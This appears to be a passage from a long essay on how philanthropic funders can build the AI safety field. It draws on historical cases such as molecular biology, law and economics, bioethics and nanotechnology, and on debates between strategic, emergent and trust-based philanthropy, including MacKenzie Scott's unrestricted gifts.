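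The knowledge base is the weakest part of the AI safety field. The Irvine Foundation wanted to spread a way of teaching that was supported by randomised trials, but AI safety has no comparable method to spread. The leading AI companies acknowledge that they do not understand how their systems work internally or how to control them reliably. Bridgespan designed its checklist for social problems and says that the 2020 version does not cover academic fields, so the checklist offers little help with a field whose main gap is an unsolved scientific problem.

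The field has prominent supporters, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but it also has well-financed opponents because AI has become important to the economy. It is less clear whether the field needs public support. The 2009 guide points out that some fields, such as conflict resolution, succeed without it. A funder who thinks safety depends on new laws would probably count weak public support as a serious gap, while one who thinks it depends on a technical breakthrough might ignore it.

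Money for AI safety is less scarce than it was. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimated that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to reducing climate risk as to AI safety. The estimate compared $9–15 billion for climate in 2023 with AI safety giving in 2024, which implies that AI safety received $450–750 million. Coefficient Giving has greatly increased its giving since then, so the ratio has probably fallen a lot.

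A new field may also depend too heavily on one funder, and more money from that funder does not solve this problem. In an appeal for more donors, Open Philanthropy wrote that conservative policy groups benefit from recognisably conservative funders, that European groups benefit from European ones, and that many grantees want only a minority of their income to come from one donor. It had a reason to stress the point, since it was seeking donors, but it was also admitting a weakness that its own grants could not fix.

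By Bridgespan's phases, AI safety is probably between emerging and forming. It has training programmes such as MATS and shared data from Epoch AI, but no agreed agenda, and Berger and Oehlsen described a "severe talent and infrastructure bottleneck". Bridgespan would therefore advise a funder to support shared organisations and bring in other donors. Coefficient Giving already does both, though it could have reached the same conclusion without a checklist.

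The checklist also doesn't tell a funder which project to support. A funder that used it might notice that the field is bad at collecting and sharing knowledge about AI incidents, but would still have to decide whether to pay for a database or a body with investigators. The checklist doesn't help much with timing either. Open Philanthropy admits that it was slow to act on its view that better AI models were making technical safety research more valuable. This mistake came to light partly because another funder, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, was already paying for some of that work.

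### Warren Weaver and molecular biology

Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017) found that funders had already tried most of the obvious methods, such as fellowships, conferences, professorships and research centres, and that these often worked. The fields it studied differed greatly in whether funders were active or passive, and in how much growth depended on events outside anyone's control.

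The best-known case of a funder deliberately shaping a science predates these checklists. In 1932 the Rockefeller Foundation hired Warren Weaver, a mathematician, to run its natural sciences programme. Weaver thought that biologists should use the tools of physics and chemistry, and rejected the common view that rational analysis could not explain most of what living things do. He called his programme "vital essences", then "experimental biology", and in 1938 "molecular biology". The Rockefeller Archive Center, which keeps the Foundation's records, describes it as "top-down science".

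The Rockefeller Foundation left much of the detail, including the design of experiments, to scientists. The historian Kohler (1976) writes in *The management of science* that the officers selected the problems and then helped individual scientists who worked on them. Weaver also looked for skilled investigators and persuaded them to take up biology, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of American donors. The Foundation credits his patient relationship-building among researchers, which followed a decade of grants for physics and chemistry.

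Of 18 Nobel Prizes for molecular biology between 1954 and 1965, 15 went to people the Foundation had supported, and Weaver calculated that the support had begun, on average, more than 19 years before the prize. But a large funder that supports many of the best scientists will have funded many prizewinners even if its grants made little difference.

Two earlier prizes show how loosely a grant and a prize can be connected. Leopold Ruzicka received his first grant, of $58,800, in 1938 and won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry the next year, so he must have done the prize-winning work mostly without the Foundation's help. Henrik Dam discovered vitamin K by accident during a cholesterol study that the Foundation funded in 1932 and 1933.

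Historians argued in the 1980s about how much the Rockefeller Foundation had shaped molecular biology. Olby (1990), in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, says that Weaver was the first to use the term for a broad research programme, but that the change in biology depended on powerful techniques biophysicists had already developed. Weaver seems to have recognised a promising development early and sped it up. The Foundation closed the programme in 1951, when industry and public funders were pursuing the same questions, and moved its natural science money towards agriculture.

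### The Olin Foundation and law and economics

Law and economics uses economic reasoning to analyse legal rules. Muehlhauser's account relies on *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008), by the political scientist Steven Teles. The field began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. Friedrich Hayek arranged for one of its founders, Aaron Director, to come to Chicago with money from a private fund.

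Henry Manne, a law professor, did the most to turn the subject into a field. He raised money for seminars that taught economics to law professors and federal judges, for a research centre at the University of Miami, and for fellowships that paid economists to take a law degree. Of his 33 fellows, 16 found academic jobs. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one of his seminars.

Much of Manne's early funding was passive, but then the John M. Olin Foundation, one of his funders, read up on law and economics and became active. From the early 1980s, it paid for programmes at elite law schools, and once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools felt pressure to follow. Eight more, including Stanford and Columbia, got Olin-funded programmes or centres between 1986 and 1989. Olin and other conservative foundations spent at least $4.45 million on the field from 1985 to 1989, a little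 over $9 million in 2017 prices.

Others therefore supplied the idea, the method and the leader. The Olin Foundation saw that a promising subject lacked a place in the most prestigious schools, and it had the money to pay for one. It was also lucky that new work in the subject came easily. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, recalled articles that took four days from the first idea to acceptance by a major law review, because so few people had applied economics to law before. A funder could spend the same sum on professorships in a harder subject and get much less.

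In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report for the Scaife Foundation that led several foundations to change what they funded in the conservative legal movement. Conservatives had set up law firms to bring public-interest cases, but had organised them by region, which tied them to local businessmen who dropped their principles when a government intervention suited them. Horowitz recommended organising by issue, relying less on business money, competing for students in the universities and giving up activities that were easy to measure but achieved little. Two firms that followed the new approach, founded in 1989 and 1991, won important cases at the Supreme Court, which none of the older firms had done on the same scale.

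Horowitz could look at a decade or so of failed organisations and ask why they had failed, which a funder of a brand-new field cannot do. His report did not produce all the movement's later successes. Conservative law students started the Federalist Society, perhaps the movement's most influential organisation, because they felt alienated from their mostly liberal schools. Teles concluded that the movement's funders succeeded through "spread betting combined with feedback and learning", and warned against copying their organisations.

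### Geriatrics and bioethics

The John A. Hartford Foundation noticed a gap by comparing the size of a field with the size of the problem. By the early 1980s, American geriatric medicine had journals, textbooks and professional societies, but it was still small for a country whose largest generation was going to grow old. The foundation stopped funding almost everything else to expand it. By 2012, it had made 560 grants worth $451 million for research centres, doctoral students, curricula, and training for doctors, nurses and social workers.

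The foundation's grantees also worked to get questions about older patients into medical licensing exams, which gave medical schools a reason to teach the subject. A school had little reason to propose this itself, so it shows what a funder can add by looking at a whole field. Muehlhauser thinks American geriatrics would have grown much more slowly without the foundation, though some of its grants disappointed and he found it hard to judge how efficiently it spent the money. The foundation planned the expansion of an existing field, which is easier than starting one.

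Muehlhauser looked most closely at bioethics, where the main ideas came from people outside the foundations. In the 1960s, heart transplants and research scandals raised ethical questions that American doctors mostly did not want to spend time on, and theologians and philosophers took them up. Daniel Callahan and Willard Gaylin founded the Hastings Center in 1969 with money from the Rockefeller Foundation and others, and the Kennedy Foundation paid for a second institute at Georgetown University in 1971. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% of schools did.

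Muehlhauser estimated that funders spent only $10–20 million on this from the late 1960s through the 1970s, and he thought they "got lucky". The historian Robert Baker argued that American doctors had left a vacuum by declining to make authoritative statements on ethics. In Britain and the Netherlands, medical societies kept control of the subject, and bioethicists had much less influence. A funder that paid for the same institutes there would probably have had less to show for it. (Gaylin was a psychiatrist, so the line between doctors and newcomers was not a sharp one.)

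### Why molecular nanotechnology stalled

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described tiny machines that could join atoms one by one and build almost anything the laws of nature allow. Small groups of advocates, sustained by philanthropists, promoted this idea, called molecular nanotechnology, for decades, but it never attracted much scientific interest. When the US government began spending heavily on nanotechnology in the early 2000s, it largely excluded Drexler and funded more feasible work in chemistry and materials science.

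The simplest explanation is that the machines may not be feasible. But Muehlhauser saw similar problems in cryonics, which is freezing people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Advocates of both ideas went to the public before doing much technical work, and they dismissed scientists in the nearest established field. Chemists and cryobiologists resented the attention, and some wrongly suspected that it had brought in a lot of money. The scientists kept the advocates out of the scientific community that could have supplied recruits. Muehlhauser was very uncertain whether any of this slowed the two fields.

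Molecular nanotechnology had a purpose, a recognised leader and loyal donors, so it might have scored reasonably well on three of the five parts of the 2009 checklist. But it lacked the respect of neighbouring scientists and evidence that its central idea would work. If a funder had asked the field's members what they needed, they would probably have said money and publicity. The chemists would have given a different answer, which is a good reason to follow Bridgespan's advice and interview sceptics.

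### What the successful cases leave out

Muehlhauser chose his cases from earlier lists of philanthropic successes, an almanac of American philanthropy, colleagues' suggestions and his own knowledge. He preferred cases that had good written histories and resembled AI safety as his organisation saw it in 2016. This suited his purpose, but people rarely write histories of fields that never formed. Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology grew slowly, but they were led by their advocates rather than by a foundation with a plan. The study includes no case in which a foundation spent $100 million on a field and got nothing.

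Studying only successful fields makes it hard to learn which methods work. Suppose funders have tried to build 100 fields and ten succeeded, eight of them with fellowships. If 72 of the 90 failures also had fellowships, then 8 of the 80 fields with fellowships succeeded, as did 2 of the 20 without them. Both rates are 10%, so fellowships made no difference. Someone who looked only at the ten successes could wrongly conclude that fellowships helped, because most of those fields had them.

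Karnofsky (2012), in *Philanthropy's Success Stories*, reviewed a casebook of foundations' achievements and often agreed that the funder had picked an important and overlooked problem. He found few cases, if any, in which the funder's strategy seemed especially clever or crucial. His intuition was that the choice of problem matters most. The casebook covers only successes, but if success usually required a clever strategy, he should still have found one often.

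Fields also grow without any funder's design, which is a reason for caution when a foundation takes credit for one. The American environmental movement had two full-time lobbyists in 1969, and by 1975 its twelve leading organisations employed 40. Foundations gave many of the new groups their first money but had almost nothing to do with most of the 12,000 or so local events on the first Earth Day in 1970.

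One of the environmental movement's most useful tools was the environmental impact statement, which a senator's bill required federal agencies to prepare. The large environmental organisations played almost no part in passing the law and did not think it very important even after it passed. They realised only later that they could sue agencies that failed to comply. Since the movement's own leaders did not recognise what they needed even when Congress provided it, an outside funder would probably not have done better.

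### Paying people to name the gaps

An applicant for an ordinary grant has to notice what the field lacks, design a project to supply it, and show that she can run it. Someone who is good at the first two but doesn't want to run an organisation has nothing to submit. Two American non-profits have recently tried to separate these three jobs.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, runs the Launch Sequence, an open call for projects that would prepare the world for advanced AI. It invites proposals from people who do not expect to lead the project themselves. If the institute selects a proposal, its staff help the author turn it into a concrete plan. They also publish the plan, introduce it to philanthropic funders and help find somebody to lead the project. The institute pays $10,000 for each proposal it publishes and $1,000 for each shorter idea it publishes.

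Paying researchers $10,000 to write down an idea is a cheap way to gather the local knowledge that Hayek thought no central office could collect. A researcher who knows that two companies would share their incident data can write that down and return to her own research. She also has less reason to keep a good idea to herself, since she has already agreed that somebody else may carry it out. But $10,000 is little to somebody who could raise millions to carry out the idea, so the most promising plans for new organisations may still go straight to funders. That would leave the Launch Sequence with good ideas from people who have other jobs.

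Atlas Computing, a non-profit led by Evan Miyazono, wants people to do this work full-time. Miyazono plans to raise money for a group of "field strategists", who would look for problems that belong to no existing organisation, work out what solving them would take, and make it easy for the right person to step in. A full-time strategist has time for the 25 to 50 interviews that Bridgespan recommends and can return to a problem when the first plan falls through, whereas a freelance author mostly writes up what she already knows. But someone paid to find gaps will tend to find them whether or not they are real, and after a few years may know less about the daily work of the field than the freelancer does.

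Both organisations assume that unnamed gaps are holding the field back. Muehlhauser's list of dozens of AI safety projects without a founder suggests that people who can fill gaps are scarcer than people who can name them. One applicant for a strategist job at Atlas had spent five to eight years pitching ideas, hoping somebody would take them up. If this experience is common, the most valuable part of the Launch Sequence is its help with finding a leader. The Royal Society offered no such help with its ineffective list of neglected subjects.

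The historical cases support combining the jobs of identifying and filling gaps about as often as separating them. Manne, the founders of the Hastings Center and the students who started the Federalist Society all filled gaps they had noticed themselves. Weaver and the Hartford Foundation identified gaps for other people to fill, but they also controlled the money and kept spending it, Weaver for 18 years and the foundation for about 30. The Institute for Progress and Atlas have to persuade somebody else to pay. The view of the field that kept a funder from thinking of their best ideas may also lead it to reject them.

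## Fixing the plan in advance or revising it

A funder that has found a gap must decide how much of its plan to settle before spending money. In strategic philanthropy, the funder sets an outcome, a causal plan to reach it and measures of progress. In emergent strategy, the funder develops the plan as it acts and revises it as conditions change. American foundations have argued about these approaches for years, mostly with social services in mind.

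### The strategic model, step by step

Paul Brest, a former president of the Hewlett Foundation in California, and Hal Harvey, who once led the climate funder ClimateWorks, set out the strategic model in their handbook *Money Well Spent*. In this model, the funder starts with an outcome. Brest explains in *Strategic Philanthropy and its Discontents* (2015) that the model does not tell donors which goals to have, but their choice affects the decisions that follow. A donor who wants to protect the environment can give unrestricted money to many groups, while one who wants to save a single bird, the greater sage-grouse, will find few groups whose own plans fit and will mostly have to pay for particular projects.

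Next, the funder writes a theory of change, which explains how certain activities would cause the outcome. Many funders turn this into a logic model, a chart of every step from the money to the result, often with a number for each step. They can use these numbers to roughly estimate the expected return, which is the benefit of success multiplied by the chance of success, compared with the cost.

The funder then picks grantees who can carry out the steps. Hewlett wanted to cut pollution from heavy construction equipment, but no organisation could do the whole job, so it made grants to several groups with expertise in technology, health or federal regulation. Brest reports that the effort persuaded the industries and the regulator to act. Finally, the funder and its grantees agree on measures of progress and change course if the measures show a problem. Brest counts planning and measurement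 as costs, so he thinks funders should collect only information that somebody is likely to use.

*Money Well Spent* includes an imaginary case in which a neighbourhood centre asks a foundation for more money because its clients need more food every winter. The centre blames seasonal unemployment, but the foundation has doubts, so the centre surveys its clients and finds that many are missing work through illness. A health official suspects flu, and the foundation and the centre consider vaccinating 3,000 residents. They estimate that they could contact 75% of the residents, that 80% of those contacted would sign up, that 60% of those would turn up, and that the vaccine would work for 90% of those vaccinated. The programme would then successfully vaccinate 972 people. If 15% of them would otherwise have caught flu, it would protect 146 workers from losing $480 each, or $70,080 in total. It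 would cost $73,700, so the foundation and the centre look for a better option.

These figures come from a critic's account, *The Problem of Strategic Philanthropy (According to Bill Schambra)* (2013). It describes the 146 workers as 15% of the original 3,000, but 15% of 3,000 is 450, so the percentage must apply to the 972. The result depends heavily on guesses. If 64% of people had turned up instead of 60%, at the same total cost, the programme would have paid for itself.

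Brest also uses expected return to defend grants that fail. An academic told him it was shocking that foundations had spent half a billion dollars on climate policy efforts with at best a 5–10% chance of success. By the reasoning behind hits-based giving, which Brest shares, a 5% chance justified the spending if success was worth more than $10 billion. The argument is sound, but a funder can use it to excuse any failure unless it wrote down the odds beforehand.

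### Schambra's speech and Brest's answer

William Schambra, of the conservative Hudson Institute, told the story of the neighbourhood centre in a speech at Hewlett in August 2013. He thought the centre should never approach that foundation again, having asked for help with emergencies and received months of speculation and no money. He said a charity that applied to 12 foundations might have to satisfy 12 different theories of change. He also argued that social science has no body of accepted findings for funders to put in their plans. He told funders to visit the centre instead and find out whether it was busy and whether local people respected it and volunteered there. If so, he said, they should "just write the damned check."

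In *Bill Schambra's Problem with Evidence-Based Philanthropy*, Brest replied with a parable set during London's cholera epidemic of 1854. The residents of Soho ask a foundation for face masks because they believe that bad air spreads the disease. The physician John Snow has found that cases cluster around the Broad Street water pump, and the foundation suggests removing its handle. The residents know their neighbourhood well but are wrong about how cholera spreads. Brest still wanted funders to listen to local people, and thought the foundation might have been wise to buy the masks while it tried to persuade people to stop drinking water from the pump.

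Schambra and Brest each chose a case that suited their argument. Food helps hungry people whatever the cause of their hunger, so the foundation could have paid for it without finding the cause, but masks were useless if cholera came from the water. Investigating causes is worth more when the value of the help depends on them, as it does in most research on AI safety. For example, a method for catching deceptive models is worth little if it relies on the wrong signs.

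### Why foundations don't revise their plans

Brest's model requires funders to correct their course, but foundations often don't. For *Beyond the Veneer of Strategic Philanthropy*, Patrizi and Heid Thompson (2010) interviewed senior foundation staff and brought together people from 28 foundations in 2008. They found that foundations typically wrote a strategy, often with consultants, and staff then moved on to the next grants. "For us, strategy is a piece of paper," one employee said. In a survey, foundations were weakest at collecting and using information after they had made a grant. When one executive asked how much his foundation had invested in each strategy, nobody knew. Staff sorted the grants and found that 55% fell outside every strategy.

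Patrizi and Heid Thompson blamed the way foundations work. Staff are pressed to handle the next application, so they have little time to study the grants they have already made. They also choose measures before anyone knows what progress would look like. Grantees who depend on the money are reluctant to report that the plan is failing. Patrizi and Heid Thompson recommended that foundations choose a few experienced grantees as partners to help write and challenge the strategy.

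Their evidence comes largely from people who were already concerned about strategy, so it may exaggerate how common the problem is. The 55% figure comes from a single foundation. They concluded that it was too early to judge strategic philanthropy because few foundations had fully tried it. But if most foundations that adopt the model leave out the revision, that is evidence against the model too, since funders need a method their staff will follow.

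### Emergent strategy

In 1985, the management scholars Henry Mintzberg and James Waters compared what company managers had intended with the pattern in what their companies did. They called a strategy deliberate if managers carried it out as intended, and emergent if a pattern developed that nobody had planned. They expected most real strategies to be a mixture of the two.

In *Strategic Philanthropy for a Complex World*, Kania, Kramer and Russell (2014) applied the idea to foundations. The three worked for FSG, a consultancy that had spent years helping funders plan, and they now thought that much of this planning suited only some problems. They divided problems into three kinds:

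| Kind of problem | Example | What a funder can predict |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Building a hospital | The cost, the time and the result |
| Complicated | Developing a vaccine | Little at first, but each attempt builds on earlier ones, and anyone can repeat a success |
| Complex | Improving the health of a whole group of people | The general direction, but not the specific results |

A foundation can move from one kind of problem to another without noticing. In schools, for example, improving teachers' performance is complicated, but raising achievement across a whole school system is complex, because what works in one school may not work in another.

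For complex problems, Kania, Kramer and Russell thought a funder should keep a clear goal but stop promising particular results. It should develop the strategy with other organisations, look for promising changes it did not cause and fund them, and strengthen the whole network instead of one solution. Its board should set goals and budgets without expecting staff to follow a detailed plan for several years.

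Their main example was the Rockefeller Foundation's $42 million programme to encourage impact investing, which aims for social benefits as well as profit. It began in 2008 with four broad aims that the foundation had agreed with leaders in the field, but no formal theory of change. In the first two years, 70% of the money went towards expanding the leading intermediaries, organisations that channel investment to social projects. In the last three years, 75% went to research, advocacy and ways for newcomers to take part. The staff had expected to win over large institutions such as pension funds, but wealthy families proved more willing to experiment. By 2010 the staff had also realised that they had overlooked government policy, and they set up a policy committee.

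Kania, Kramer and Russell say that $6 billion of new money went into impact investments over four years, and that three-quarters of this growth could be "tied directly" to Rockefeller. That would be more than $100 for every dollar Rockefeller spent. But about 100 other organisations were promoting the same idea, so nobody can divide the credit that precisely. The example is also a single success, chosen by consultants who were recommending the method.

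Rockefeller's approach may not have been very different from Brest's. Katherine Fulton, who led the consultants advising Rockefeller, wrote in a comment published by Deloitte (2021), "Rockefeller had a strategy. It just didn't have a very precise strategic plan." She said its staff had strong hypotheses based on research. Brest replied to the article in 2014 that simple and complex problems lie on a continuum and that funders have to predict and adapt in both. For example, a campaigner who spends money persuading one senator is predicting that this senator will influence others. Brest also worried that funders might call a problem complex to avoid planning.

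Jodi Nelson, a foundation executive, pointed out in her reply that critics had made the same complaint about the "logical framework", a planning form that aid agencies adopted in the 1990s. Agencies kept using it anyway. This might mean the form was useful, or only that critics had no alternative that was as easy to fill in.

Both sides want clear goals and regular revision, but they disagree about whether a funder should commit to predicted results at the start and how much of the plan should belong to other organisations.

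### Harvey's regret and Kramer's new theory

In 2016 Harvey expressed regret in a Chronicle of Philanthropy opinion article. He described strategic philanthropy's failures as "good intentions, badly applied", and warned grantmakers not to think they knew everything or smother grantees with procedures. Nonprofit Quarterly's *The Strategic Philanthropy Crowd Qualified Apologies R Us* objected that he blamed the people who had taken the idea too far, rather than the idea that those with the money should make the strategy.

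According to *Once the "800-Pound Gorilla," ClimateWorks Charts a New Course*, Harvey's former organisation, ClimateWorks, paid the consultancy McKinsey nearly $45 million, mainly for a strategy to cut emissions by 2030. The plan divided the work into six regions and five economic sectors and estimated the possible savings for each of the 30 combinations. A funder that has paid that much for a plan may be slow to admit that some of the estimates were wrong. *Grants Can Create Dysfunction at Charities*, a later piece by Harvey and Brest, warns that confusion over whether the donor's strategy or the charity's takes priority can prevent a grant from doing any good.

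Mark Kramer, one of the three writers who had recommended emergent strategy, went further in *Where Strategic Philanthropy Went Wrong* (Kramer and Phillips, 2024). Kramer and Phillips argue that strategic philanthropy rests on a mistaken belief, which they trace to the industrialist Andrew Carnegie, that rich donors know best how to solve poor people's problems. They recommend "empowerment philanthropy", which funds cash transfers, mutual-aid groups for poor families, and voter registration and education. People would then set their own goals, and governments would respond to them.

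Nelson and Twersky (2024), both of the Arthur M. Blank Family Foundation, defended the strategic model in the same journal, the Stanford Social Innovation Review. They called its description a caricature and said they knew of no foundation that thought it could replace government. GiveDirectly, the charity that made cash transfers popular, received early grants from Google and from Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's main funder. Funders who practise strategic philanthropy also paid for a 12-year study of basic income. Nelson and Twersky argued that these examples showed that giving people cash could be part of a strategy.

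Levine (2024), in *Friday Notes, May 31, 2024*, thought that strategic philanthropy required only a goal, a theory about how to reach it, and a way to measure progress and adjust. That definition fits empowerment philanthropy and almost any careful funder, so it is hard to find evidence against strategic philanthropy defined this way. Buchanan (2024), in *Here We Go Again (and Again and Again)*, complained that Kramer had promoted four different approaches in 25 years. He thought the best approach depended on the goal, because poor people often know what they need, but a grant to invent a vaccine should go to someone with the expertise to do it.

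### Can national statistics show that a style of giving failed?

Kramer and Phillips support their argument with national figures. Americans gave $55 billion to charity in 1980 and $485 billion in 2022. Kramer and Phillips call this a 300% increase after inflation, but consumer prices were about 3.5 times as high by 2022, so the real increase was closer to 150%. Over the same period, the poverty rate hardly changed, homelessness rose by nearly 600%, and the maternal death rate doubled.

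These figures cover gifts of every kind. Kramer and Phillips themselves say that nearly two-thirds of the money goes to religion, universities, the arts, medical research and work abroad. The remaining $150 billion or so includes donations to food banks as well as grants from foundations with elaborate plans, so the total is no basis for judging whether strategic giving did better or worse than other giving. It is also no basis for judging what would have happened without the gifts, and Kramer and Phillips concede that conditions might have been worse.

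Even a very successful programme would barely change national figures. If a foundation spent $50 million and permanently lifted 10,000 people out of poverty, the poverty rate in the United States, which has about 333 million people, would fall by 0.003 percentage points. It would take more than 300 such programmes to lower the rate by one point. Kramer and Phillips mention a real programme that sends nurses to visit first-time mothers and reaches less than 4% of births to low-income families. Even if the visits halved the rate of some complication among the mothers they reached, the rate for all low-income mothers would fall by less than 2%. That supports Kramer and Phillips's view that charity is too small to solve national problems, but it also means that national statistics cannot show that the programme failed.

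They also observe that countries where people give the most to charity tend to do badly on social measures. But people may give more where the state provides less, in which case weak welfare states would explain both the poor results and the high level of giving.

Their evidence about government is better. When Congress expanded a tax credit for families with children, child poverty halved, and it rose again when the expansion ended. The effect could show up in the national rate because the change was sudden, reached families across the country, and was then reversed, but few grants have any of these features.

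The defenders of strategic philanthropy have not proved their case either. Nelson and Twersky list successes such as hospice care and the near-elimination of polio, but a list of successes cannot show how often the method fails. Brest admitted that it would be hard to design an experiment comparing strategic philanthropy with other giving, and that the case for it rests on a belief that pursuing an outcome systematically makes success more likely.

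### A five-year programme whose main assumption fails

Suppose a funder wants AI companies to share reports of serious incidents and will spend $2 million a year on this for five years. It assumes that companies keep quiet to protect their trade secrets, so it pays a team to write software that removes confidential details. It expects five companies to be sending reports after two years, and 20 after five. After two years the software works, but only one company uses it. Lawyers at the other companies say they fear the reports could help people sue the companies.

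If the funder keeps to its plan, it pays the software team for three more years. The team may meet its target by persuading companies to send in trivial reports, while serious incidents stay secret.

If the funder follows Brest's advice, it checks the results against its theory of change. The software worked but the companies still did not report, so the funder must have been wrong about their motives. It ends the project, spends $1 million so the team can finish properly and find other work, and has $5 million left to develop legal protection for companies that report.

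An emergent funder might start by meeting companies, lawyers and insurers, who suggest three explanations: trade secrets, lawsuits, and doubt that anyone would read the reports. The funder splits the first two years' $4 million equally among projects on all three. When lawsuits turn out to be the main obstacle, it spends the remaining $6 million on them, bringing its total spending on that problem to about $7.3 million.

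| How the funder runs the programme | Spent on the right problem if trade secrets are the obstacle | Spent on the right problem if lawsuits are the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the plan | $10 million | $0 |
| Plans, then revises after two years | $10 million | $5 million |
| Starts with three projects, then concentrates | $7.3 million | $7.3 million |

Let *p* be the probability that trade secrets are the obstacle. A funder that plans and then revises will spend an average of 10*p* + 5(1 − *p*) million dollars on the right problem. That equals 7.3 when *p* is about 0.47. So the funder should start with one plan if it is more than 47% sure of its main assumption, and with several projects otherwise.

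The threshold changes if foundations behave as Patrizi and Heid Thompson found. If there is only an even chance that the funder will act on its two-year review, it needs to be about 64% sure before starting with one plan. But if the emergent funder spends an extra $1 million on staff to keep in close touch with the field, the threshold falls to about 27%. The example also assumes that the right explanation is one of the three, and that a mistake shows up as quickly in a small project as in a large one.

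The cheapest improvement works under either approach. The funder could have asked a dozen company lawyers about their objections before paying for any software.

### What applies to building a research field

Brest made an exception for research in his model. Nobody can specify the results of basic research in advance, so he thought a donor could support an institution with a strong record and let it decide how to use the money. That is close to responsive grantmaking. When nobody could define the problem, he recommended trying several approaches and setting clearer goals as the problem became better understood.

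The Hewlett Foundation used this approach in cybersecurity. Strong encryption protects people's messages but can also hide terrorists' plans, and people disagree about which matters more. The foundation decided not to promote particular solutions and instead paid to build a field that could develop them. The largest AI safety funder did much the same in its early years.

Parts of AI safety fit the strategic model better. Building a reliable test for dangerous behaviour is a complicated problem in Kania, Kramer and Russell's sense, because once one laboratory has a test that works, others can repeat it. Persuading rival companies and governments to act on the results is a complex one. A funder could set milestones for the team building the test and leave the people working on adoption free to change tactics.

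Research grantees also hide bad news, and the problem may be worse in a field where one funder supplies much of the money. Schambra worried about a charity that had to satisfy 12 foundations with 12 theories. A small research field can have the opposite problem, where one funder's theory shapes nearly every proposal and few people are in a position to say it is wrong.

The case for empowerment applies less well to researchers. Randomised trials have found that poor families, the people cash grants are meant to help, generally use the money to improve their lives. Researchers are not the beneficiaries of safety research, and may prefer projects that advance their careers. The public would benefit, but cannot easily judge which research it needs. A funder can still rely on researchers' knowledge of their own work, as Hayek would have advised, but researchers have no right to a funder's money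 comparable to poor people's right to run their own lives.

Nobody can count the catastrophes that AI safety grants prevent, so a funder has a good reason to write down a theory of change even if it expects to abandon it. The funder can check the theory's assumptions within a year or two, but it might wait decades to see the outcome, or never see it.

Revising a plan is also more disruptive in research than in many social programmes. A doctoral student who joins a project needs about five years of support and cannot easily move to a new subject when the funder changes its plan. Some funders therefore prefer long unrestricted grants, as advocates of trust-based philanthropy recommend. Others keep the right to redirect a programme. For example, ARIA, a British government research agency, changed the course of its work on safeguards for AI. Funders that keep this right can still guarantee salaries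 for the full five years and tell researchers at the start that their questions may change.

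## Giving unrestricted money

A funder can avoid committing to a bad plan by leaving the planning to its grantees. In trust-based philanthropy, it looks for organisations whose judgement it trusts, gives them unrestricted money for several years and asks for little paperwork. Some foundations gave this way for decades before the method had a name. The Trust-Based Philanthropy Project, which set out in 2020 to promote the method across the United States with $1.5 million from seven foundations, has done the most to spread it (The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Grant Makers Push for More Trust in Relationships With Nonprofits* (2020)).

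### How the method works

According to the Trust-Based Philanthropy Project's *Six Practices of Trust-Based Grantmaking*, a funder should:

- give multi-year, unrestricted funding, because the work is long-term and unpredictable
- do the homework, which means researching possible grantees itself instead of making them prove their worth before it invites a proposal
- simplify and streamline paperwork
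- be transparent and responsive
- ask grantees for feedback and act on it
- offer support beyond the cheque, such as introductions to other donors.

The reasons for giving unrestricted money are partly moral. In *It's time to address power and build equity in philanthropy*, the Trust-Based Philanthropy Project describes the aim as "redistributing power" from donors to the groups they fund. Its glossary describes grants as "risk capital" from which funders should not expect predictable results (Trust-Based Philanthropy Project (2023)). A strategic funder would be reluctant to accept that, since it compares actual results with predicted ones to find out whether its plan is failing.

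MacKenzie Scott, who received a 4% stake in Amazon when she divorced its founder, is the best-known donor of unrestricted money. She has given away more than $26 billion since 2019, according to Fortune (2026). She chose most of her early grantees through what her organisation, Yield Giving, calls "quiet research", in which her staff studied charities without inviting applications. Many leaders first heard of the gift in a phone call.

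| Step | What the Project recommends | What Scott's team did |
|---|---|---|
| Finding grantees | Open applications or invitations, with no consensus on which is better | Searched without taking applications |
| Checking them | The funder does most of the work | Looked for stable finances, several years of results, evidence of outcomes and experienced leaders who represented the community |
| Use of the money | Anything within the grantee's mission | The same |
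| How long it lasts | Several years | Paid all at once, with no deadline for spending it |
| Reporting | Short and simple | Little or none |

In an early survey of recipients, only 44% said that Scott's team had interviewed them, and 28% had to supply financial documents, but the checking was still selective. Scott's team took an active role in deciding which problems and places mattered and in finding the organisations, then left the organisations to decide what to do. Karnofsky similarly advised funders to back strong leaders with few conditions. In the economists' model of delegation, the funder does research to find grantees whose goals are close enough to its own that it can safely let them decide.

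Paying everything at once also removes a protection that multi-year grants usually have. A funder that pays a five-year grant in annual instalments can stop paying if the organisation collapses in the second year.

### What the recipients said

The Center for Effective Philanthropy, a non-profit that studies and advises foundations, followed Scott's gifts for three years. Its first survey drew 277 replies from more than 700 recipients (Fortune, 2022). *Breaking the Mold* (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues, 2025) reports the last survey, sent in June 2024 to 1,894 organisations that had received a gift through quiet research, of which 813 (43%) replied. The Center also surveyed 777 foundation heads, of whom 243 (31%) replied.

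The median gift was $5 million, or 77% of what the recipient had spent in the previous year. The median grant from the larger staffed foundations in the Center's records was $123,000, about one-fortieth as much. Nearly 90% of recipients said the gift had moderately or significantly strengthened their long-term finances, and 70% said it had significantly strengthened their ability to achieve their mission. Most recipients (81%) had no challenges in receiving or using the money, and 2% had a major one. About two-thirds had hired people with the money, typically two, and almost all of these recipients had kept the posts.

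These answers are good evidence about things a leader knows at first hand, such as whether the posts still exist or a donor has pulled out. Missing replies probably don't explain the low rate of major problems. Even if such problems were five times as common among the charities that didn't reply, at 10%, the rate for all recipients would still be under 7%. However, the researchers dropped 16 charities whose leaders they could not reach, and a charity that had closed would have been among the hardest to reach.

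The survey is much weaker evidence that the money did good. Leaders can't know how their organisations would have done without it, and they had reason to speak well of a donor who might give again. About a third of the organisations were collecting no information on the gift's effects, 44% counted the people they served, and 2% were running a randomised trial. The Center had a $10 million grant from Scott, though it paid for the study with other donors' money and worked independently of her.

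### What the tax returns show

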